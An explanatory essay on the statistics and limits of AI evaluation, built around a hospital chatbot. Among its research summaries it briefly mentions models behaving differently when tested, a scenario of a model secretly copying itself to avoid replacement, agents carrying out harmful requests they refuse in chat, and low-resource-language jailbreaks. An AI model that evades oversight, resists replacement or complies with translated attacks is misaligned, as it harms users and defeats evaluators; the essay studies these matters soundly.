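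In one pair of attempts, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for a particular piece of code in one attempt, and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

An average can hide this inconsistency. One of the agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. Someone who can check the work and try again may care about the 52.9 percent. The hospital should care about how many questions its system answers correctly every time, because a patient who gets a bad answer may not ask again.

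Most papers report a single run, but Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same, yet the score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. Beyond that, the agent could succeed with previously impossible approaches, such as installing large software packages. The strict and generous limits were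 in effect different tests, because the strict ones rewarded economical work. Anthropic suggests scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

Large differences in score are much more reliable. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one run is nearly always enough to detect a 10-point improvement. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs, despite variation in prompts and settings. A noisy score is still useful if the reader knows roughly how noisy it is. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that policymakers who ignore evaluations because they are imperfect end up with no evidence.

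### Choosing the best of many scores

Noise in scores becomes a bias when someone can choose which score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The researchers combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

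Singh and colleagues found that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

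The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, well within their margins of about 20 points either way. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise every time. Margins of that size imply a standard error of roughly 10 points, so if 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Repeating the test on the winning version would tend to lower its score, but a reader who sees only the published score has no reason to suspect that the test needs repeating.

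Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. Their judgments about fairness should be read with care for that reason, though the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on those judgments. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score, with no option to withdraw any, and limit how many private versions a company can test at once.

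"The Leaderboard Illusion" showed that a model can learn what scores well on Chatbot Arena without improving much at other tasks. Raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

### Public tests and private tests

Contamination is a more direct form of this problem. It occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can do well by remembering. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method, reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory but fail on tests released after their training data ended.

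This can happen without anyone cheating. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people post and discuss test questions. Manheim adds that even when the questions don't leak, developers often aim for good results on well-known tests or train on similar material. Agents that can search the web may find the answers during the test.

A score can be reproducible even when it is contaminated by test answers in the model's training data. The vendor can repeat the score, and an outside team can reproduce it from the published materials, because the model's memorized answers are the same whoever runs the test. Only a replication with new questions is likely to reveal the contamination.

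Anyone can rerun a public test, inspect its questions and dispute the marking, but any developer can also train on it. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sensible and the marking is fair. If the hospital's vendor publishes its 520 prompts, it could adjust the next version of the chatbot until it handles exactly those 520. The vendor couldn't do this with 520 new prompts that an auditor wrote and kept secret, but patients would have to trust the auditor's account of what those prompts were like.

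Evaluators have to send even secret questions to wherever the model is hosted. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service is often the best reference for how a model should perform, but tends to offer weaker data security than outside hosts. An evaluator who wants to protect a private test may therefore choose a host that runs the model less reliably.

Some arrangements ease the dilemma. Evaluators can write new questions for each model and publish them after testing it, so that anyone can inspect the questions but the model could not have been trained on them beforehand. But good questions are expensive to write, and a small test is imprecise. A score of 80 percent on 30 questions, for example, has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Alternatively, the owner of a private test can let a second evaluator rerun it in confidence. The public still has to trust the evaluators, but a mistake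 would go undetected only if both teams missed it.

### Reproducible and wrong

Suppose the hospital's vendor fixes the version and settings, an outside team reproduces the result, and a second team replicates it with secret prompts. All three use the same written definition, under which a reply is dangerous if it recommends something harmful.

A chatbot that answered every message with "Please read your leaflet" would pass every time. It would never recommend anything harmful, its score would not vary between runs, and contamination would not be a concern. But it would give the same reply to a patient who described the signs of a stroke.

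The result would be reproducible because the same procedure would keep giving the same answer. Reproducibility does not establish construct validity, which is whether the procedure measures what patients need. Further runs would only confirm that the chatbot passes. Someone would discover the danger only by questioning the definition or looking at what happens to patients.

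## What finite tests can prove about cases that were not tested

Suppose the hospital's clinicians correct their definition, so that a reply also counts as dangerous if it fails to send a patient with signs of a stroke to emergency care. The chatbot answers 520 prompts again, and the clinicians again find no dangerous reply. Patients will ask many thousands of questions that nobody tested. The clinicians can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the chatbot will give dangerous replies to those questions, if the 520 prompts meet two conditions.

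### The limit that a clean result sets

Let *p* be the share of questions that get a dangerous reply. Each question has a 1 − *p* chance of getting an acceptable one. If the questions are independent, the chance of *n* acceptable replies in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1 percent, 520 acceptable replies in a row would happen only about 0.5 percent of the time, so a rate that high is hard to believe after such a result. With *p* at 0.1 percent, the same result would happen 59 percent of the time.

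The usual cut-off is 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

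| Clean trials in a row | 95 percent upper limit | Failures per million at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 520 | 0.57 percent | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

The hospital's result is therefore compatible with up to about 5,700 dangerous replies in a million one-question conversations. The real number could be 50 or zero, and the test can't distinguish those cases from 5,700. The "95 percent" means that if the chatbot's failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would find no dangerous replies. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit.

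### What the limit assumes

The first condition is that the prompts are independent, and rewordings of the same situation are not. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.1 percent. If wording makes no difference (*ρ* = 1), they carry only as much information as 52 prompts, and the limit is 5.6 percent. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula gives only a rough approximation, but the correction always raises the limit.

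Readers also need to know what the testers counted as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many were harmful. One of the four prompts drew harmful responses in about half of its samples. Readers can estimate the failure rate per prompt (between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, with 95 percent confidence) but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. The hospital has a similar problem if patients ask several questions at a time. If each question carries an independent 0.57 percent risk, 5.6 percent of ten-question conversations would include a dangerous reply.

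The second condition is that the prompts are drawn in the same way as the questions patients will ask. The hospital's staff wrote their prompts as adult patients would. If 2 percent of real questions come from parents of infants and the chatbot gets all of them wrong, the true failure rate is at least 2 percent, more than three times the supposed limit. Testing another 5,000 adult prompts would not reveal these failures. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test questions to the real ones, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

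The usual benchmarks don't show how a model will handle ordinary users' questions. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. They are meant to resemble what attackers write, and they may, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

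The hospital could do better by running a supervised pilot and drawing 520 questions at random from the log. Random drawing also mostly solves the first problem, because near-duplicates appear in the sample about as often as they do in use. The limit would hold for patients like those in the pilot, as long as the model does not behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### How far a clean result should move a doubter

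Kaur calculates how much more confident the hospital should be after the test than before, which an upper limit doesn't show. The method compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is bad and fails at some rate. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the bad model divided by the chance of one from the acceptable model. Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is bad by this ratio gives the odds after it.

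Suppose the bad model fails on 1 percent of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5 percent. The bad model would pass all 520 prompts 0.54 percent of the time, and the acceptable one 7.4 percent of the time, so a clean result is nearly 14 times as likely from the acceptable model. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the model is bad at about 7 percent.

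If both failure rates are ten times lower, the bad model passes 59 percent of the time and the acceptable one 77 percent. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.77, so the same person should lower their probability that the model is bad from 50 percent to only 44 percent. A clean test is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. To cut the odds that the model is bad by a factor of ten, a tester needs 458 prompts without a failure if the bad model fails on 1 percent of prompts, but 4,602 if it fails on 0.1 percent.

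How large a shift the hospital should ask for depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs the odds to fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 percent, 9,204 at one in a thousand and 92,097 at one in ten thousand.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that a single result can produce within a given budget. Under a weak standard that asks only for the odds that a model is bad to halve, 100,000 independent trials with no failures are enough only if the bad model's failure rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this, since nobody has good measurements. For dangers that may be, Kaur recommends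 relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

The figure of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer that runs a million trials lowers the boundary to 1.4 in a million. Making the trials independent is harder than running more of them. If the 100,000 prompts come from templates that each produced 25 variants, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the boundary rises to about 4.7 in 100,000. Testers can also count borderline replies as failures, which makes failures more common and easier to measure, but the result then covers borderline replies as well as dangerous ones.

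Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. If the bad model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is bad by a factor of 1.3, while one failure raises them by a factor of 1.5. The failure is stronger evidence at that rate, but the two are equally strong at 1.33 failures in a thousand, and the clean result is stronger above that. At a rate of 1 percent, the clean run cuts the odds by a factor of 14, while a single failure shifts them by a factor of 7.

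In that last comparison, at 1 percent, the single failure also counts in the model's favour. A bad model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so exactly one failure is more likely with an acceptable model. With 520 prompts, this is true whenever the bad model's failure rate is above 2.67 in a thousand. A single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean record only when that rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in a thousand. The comparison also assumes that an acceptable model sometimes fails. If "acceptable" meant that the model never fails, one genuine failure would prove the model unacceptable, whatever the bad model's failure rate.

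Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert who spends a week trying to get dangerous advice from a chatbot would succeed against 90 percent of bad models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the expert fails, the odds that the model is bad drop by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts at a failure rate of one in a thousand. But if the expert would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed attempt cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur made up these percentages to show the method. Measuring real ones would require trying the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and almost no developer publishes that figure.

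An expert's hundred attempts in a week count as one trial because each attempt builds on the last. Counting them as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

Several methods reduce the number of trials needed. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) describes a procedure that checks results as they come in and stops when they are clear enough. When the capability is absent, it needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average. *Cer-Eval* (2025) uses 20 to 40 percent fewer test questions by choosing them adaptively. These savings help, but cutting 3 million trials by 40 percent still leaves 1.8 million.

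Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a developer tests for 20 dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of a false all-clear, it could easily miss one. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by 20, giving 0.25 percent for each test. This equals 5 percent squared, so each test needs twice as many clean trials. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

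### Failures too rare to wait for

Engineers faced the same problem with software that flies aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten copies. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three times the average wait without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the requirement.

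Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this. Butler and Finelli reanalysed an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. After the first fix, the program failed on 98 percent of inputs, and after the sixth, on 0.08 percent. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would make it reliable enough, but rarer bugs take longer to appear, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Similarly, a vendor that corrects every dangerous reply it finds may well be improving its chatbot quickly, but the remaining failures become harder to find as they become rarer.

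In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly concluded that, for someone with no prior opinion of a program, a period without failures gives only about an even chance of another of the same length. By this reasoning, the hospital's 520 clean replies give about a 50 percent chance that the next 520 will be clean. A person with good reasons to trust the chatbot could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

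In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, did a similar calculation for driverless cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The software would have to stay the same throughout, and the miles would have to resemble the ones people drive, including those in snow and city traffic.

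Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft or cars. Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their result for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. A chatbot vendor can shorten this further by sending prompts to thousands of copies at once.

The bottleneck is judging the replies. To show that fewer than one reply in a million is dangerous, someone has to check 3 million replies. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A second language model could grade them much faster, but the one-in-a-million limit would then cover only the kinds of danger that the grader can recognise.

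Statistical testing works well when the target is less demanding. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. If the hospital would accept one dangerous reply in a thousand, 3,000 safe replies to randomly drawn questions would be enough. A small team could check those in a few weeks.

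### When tests can certify a whole family of tasks

So far the limit applies to one stream of questions. A vendor that sells to 20 hospital wards wants to make a claim about each ward and may hope to avoid testing 20 times. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) shows when this is possible.

Their positive result concerns average failure rates. In the worst case, the wards have nothing in common, so testers can't use results from one ward to estimate the failure rate in another, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of wards. If the wards get similar questions in different proportions, testers can draw one shared set of questions and reweight the results for each ward. Suppose every ward gets questions about blood thinners and wound care, with blood thinners making up between 20 and 80 percent. The testers draw half their questions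 from each topic. For a ward at 80 percent, they count each blood-thinner result 1.6 times (0.8 divided by 0.5) and each wound-care result 0.4 times (0.2 divided by 0.5).

The reweighted results are noisier, and the noise depends on how far each ward is from the shared set. Wu and colleagues measure this distance with a quantity *V*, called the χ²-radius, which is the distance to the worst-fitting ward when the testers choose the shared set as well as possible. To estimate every ward's failure rate to within a margin *ε*, with a chance *δ* of any error larger than that, the number of tests needed for *m* wards grows no faster than

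(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

For the wards in the example, 1 + *V* is at most 1.36, however many wards there are. For 20 wards with no questions in common, it is 20. Apart from its effect on 1 + *V*, the number of wards matters only through its logarithm, so adding wards that overlap with the existing ones has little effect.

This guarantee requires testers to know in advance the whole family of wards and how likely each question is in each ward. The shared set must also include every question that any ward might ask, and the model must stay fixed. Wu and colleagues leave the case where testers know only part of the family to future work. If the vendor signs up a children's ward whose questions are unlike those of the other wards, the guarantee does not cover it. An average with a margin of 1 percentage point also does not rule out failures that happen once in a thousand questions.

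The negative result concerns rules that a model should follow without exception. Suppose a program should accept every 40-digit string of zeros and ones, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. A second program accepts all of them except a hidden block of a million consecutive strings. A tester who tries 270,000 strings has at most about a one in four chance of hitting the block. If every test passes, the tester can't tell whether the program has no failures or a million.

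Choosing later strings based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result before the first failure looks the same. Knowing that the program is short doesn't help either, because rejecting everything between two numbers takes very little code. Wu and colleagues prove the general version of this result for Boolean circuits, a simple mathematical model of computation, and show that it holds even when the tester tries more inputs than it would take to describe the whole circuit.

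The rule of three still applies here. From 270,000 clean strings drawn at random, the tester can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 90,000 strings fail. This is true, since the hidden block makes up less than one in a million strings. That is reassuring if users send random strings, but much less so if an attacker knows where the block is or one group of users happens to send strings from it.

Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for language models but haven't proved them. Language models learn from examples, so they may well answer similar questions similarly instead of failing on an arbitrary hidden block. A few tests can establish a great deal when testers know how the cases are linked. Suppose a program computes a parity function, which checks whether certain digits of the input include an odd number of ones. The tester knows this, but doesn't know whether the program checks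 the right digits. Any wrong selection of digits gives the wrong answer for exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error only about once in a million times. Nobody has found a comparable fact about language models that would let testers work out from 520 replies how a model would answer every other question.

### Proof for every input

Formal verification can show that a program behaves correctly on inputs nobody has tried. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it. A separate program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

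Suppose the hospital's system includes a small program that caps doses. If a requested dose is above the maximum, the program returns the maximum. Otherwise, it returns the requested dose, which is no higher than the maximum. Every request falls into one of these two cases, so the output never exceeds the maximum. Testers could try thousands of numbers, but this proof doesn't depend on a sample or on which doses patients request.

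Proofs about useful software are far longer, and until 2026 they took experts years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested code fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines.

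OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them. The fuzz tests checked for the right kind of failure and could run far more trials than any team of clinicians, yet they still missed these bugs. This is good evidence that the gap between finite tests and proof matters in practice.

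People don't have to trust the model that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have also verified. By the end of October 2026, people had applied the method to the x86 instruction set, which is harder to model than the RISC-V set used for the 123 libraries but much more widely used. Leip (2026) presented a proof in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that covers a running Linux program from start to finish. The proof is about the compiled program itself, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

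### What a proof covers

A proof shows that a program meets a specification when run on a mathematical model of a computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those bounds, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The specification does not require correct output, so a library for reading images could satisfy it and still return the wrong picture.

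The dose program has the same weakness. If someone enters a maximum of 50 milligrams instead of 5, the proof remains valid, but the program will allow doses up to ten times the safe maximum. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal methods but is not much more confident in a system just because it has been formally verified, since it could still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

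Some properties of the system around a chatbot are precise enough to specify. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes over time, with operators for "always" and "eventually". The vendor could write "always, a reply reaches the patient only after the safety filter has checked it" and prove this about a model of its system. Such a proof is valuable, but it covers only what the vendor included in the model. Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms where its biological weapons filters were off, and a proof about the platforms it had in mind could have been correct even while those filters were off.

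Researchers can also prove things about neural networks themselves. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The inputs were a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and the researchers could specify exactly which advice was wrong for a given range of inputs. Language models are much larger, which makes proofs about them harder, but faster computers and better provers may reduce that difficulty.

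They won't provide a specification for "harmless to people". Wayne writes that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". For the hospital, the property would have to classify every possible reply to every possible patient as harmful or harmless. "Take two tablets now" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another who took two an hour ago and didn't mention it. Whether the reply does harm also depends on whether the patient understands it, believes it and has the right bottle. None of these facts appear in the text that a proof would examine.

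The hospital could instead specify something narrower, such as "every reply to a message containing the words 'chest pain' includes the emergency number". A few lines of ordinary code could add the number, and someone could prove that the code always does so. But the chatbot could include the number and still tell the patient to wait until morning, and a patient who writes "my chest feels tight" would not trigger the rule.

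## Why results do not carry over to every population and task

The hospital could truthfully report that every reply to a message containing "chest pain" includes the emergency number. Patients want to know whether the advice is safe. The report would show that the advice is safe only if the score measures safety (construct validity) and the result holds for people and questions outside the test (external validity).

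### From a score to the property it is named after

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Software marks an answer right if it exactly matches the stored one. Both the choice of problems and the marking can therefore make a claim about reasoning misleading. A model might reproduce a memorized answer, or reason correctly and be marked wrong for writing "12.0" instead of "12".

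Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmarks justify this kind of inference. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the claims made in its paper.

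Most of the articles (78.2 percent) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of harmlessness, were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 percent, all the questions came from whatever datasets were easily available, and in another 27.0 percent, some did. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4 percent) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

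Questions chosen for convenience can differ from other questions in ways that affect how well a model does. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it doesn't show how developers design their private safety tests today. A poorly defined benchmark may still measure something useful, but a reader can't tell what a high score on it means.

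### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model to judge it or say how it would act. In TrustLLM, for example, the model reads that it is babysitting and has to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers tell us little about what an agent built on the same model would do.

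In one example, a model at an AI company is about to be replaced. A questionnaire states this plainly, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. A model working as an agent might find the same news in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice or offer it two options. It could act through a long series of commands, each harmless by itself, and change its plan as results came back. Its scaffold would also give it a memory and prompt it to plan. The inputs, possible actions, interaction and internal processing all differ from those in the questionnaire.

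The most direct evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from experiments that tested models both in chat and as agents. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a trick to get past their training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate at a number puzzle from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent. This is weaker support because it shows only that agents can do more, which doesn't mean they would choose differently.

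The best reply is that a questionnaire can predict behaviour without resembling it. Psychologists ask people whether they enjoy parties, and the answers are a good measure of extraversion if people who say yes also act more sociably. Researchers could give 30 models a safety questionnaire, run them as agents, and check whether those with the best answers behave best. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept this standard. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that it is an open empirical question whether the answers carry over to behaviour. Their objection doesn't apply to narrower uses, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgments.

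This reply justifies using questionnaires as a quick first screen, since a model that says it would harm the child deserves a closer look. It doesn't yet justify calling a model safe on the basis of good answers. Anyone who makes that claim needs to show that answers correlate with conduct, and the experiments that tested both found good answers alongside bad conduct.

The hospital's chatbot only writes text, so testing it with text makes sense. If the vendor later lets it change prescriptions, asking the chatbot whether it would change one without a doctor's approval would be a poor test. The vendor should give it a dummy pharmacy system and see what it does.

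### How a good average hides a small group

Suppose the test does measure dangerous advice. The result may still not hold for every group of patients. Say that 1 percent of the chatbot's questions come from people on dialysis, whose kidneys can't clear many drugs at the normal rate. The chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 20 percent of their questions and to 0.1 percent of everyone else's. Its overall failure rate is

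0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

A hospital that accepts dangerous replies to up to 0.5 percent of questions would approve an AI model that gives about 299 such replies in 100,000 questions. But 200 of them would go to dialysis patients, who asked only 1,000 of the questions.

A random sample of 520 questions would include about five from dialysis patients. There is a 35 percent chance that the chatbot would answer all of their questions acceptably, in which case the testers would see no problem.

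To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in a group is below 1 percent, testers need 299 questions from that group without a failure, by the same calculation that gave the limit for the whole chatbot. If they draw questions at random from all patients, they need about 30,000 to get 299 from people on dialysis, but they can collect just the 299 at a dialysis clinic. Comparing two groups takes more questions, about 2,300 from each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 percent and 2 percent.

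The number of groups becomes a problem when traits combine. Each yes-or-no trait, such as whether a patient is on dialysis, is over 75, or reads fluently, doubles the number of possible combinations.

| Yes-or-no traits | Combinations | Questions needed at 299 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 598 |
| 5 | 32 | 9,568 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 306,176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 314 million |

Dividing patients by 20 traits would create more groups than most hospitals have patients, so many of the groups would be empty. No evaluation can show that a chatbot is safe for each possible group separately.

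Testers need far fewer questions if they check traits one or two at a time. Ten traits define 20 simple groups, such as everyone over 75, and 598 questions can cover them all, because each question counts towards one group for every trait. The ten traits also define 180 groups based on two traits, such as people over 75 who are on dialysis. About 1,200 questions can cover all of those if testers balance the sample so that every pair of values appears equally often. Testers would then have to reweight the results to match real patients, and they could miss a problem that appears only when three traits coincide. But 1,200 questions is manageable, and would expose the dialysis problem in the example.

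How often a model gives harmful answers can depend heavily on the language of the request. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1 percent of the requests got a harmful answer in English, compared with 53 percent in Zulu. An attacker who could try each request in four languages with little training text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, would have succeeded with 79 percent of them.

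Those figures are for an old model and can't be assumed to hold for a current one. They also concern people seeking harmful help, whereas the hospital is worried about honest patients getting bad advice. There is far more training text in Polish than in Zulu, so the gap for a Polish patient could be much smaller. The hospital would have to measure the gap, because 520 clean replies in English are compatible with a gap of any size.

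### The same model with and without the public

Results can also fail to carry over when a member of the public uses the model, even if the model and the medical problem stay the same. Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, also led *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

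The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
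| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The 301 people in the control group chose about as well, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

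Much of the medical knowledge was lost in the conversation. Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, about a third of which were correct, and participants weren't good at picking the right ones. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, and to the other, to lie down in a dark room.

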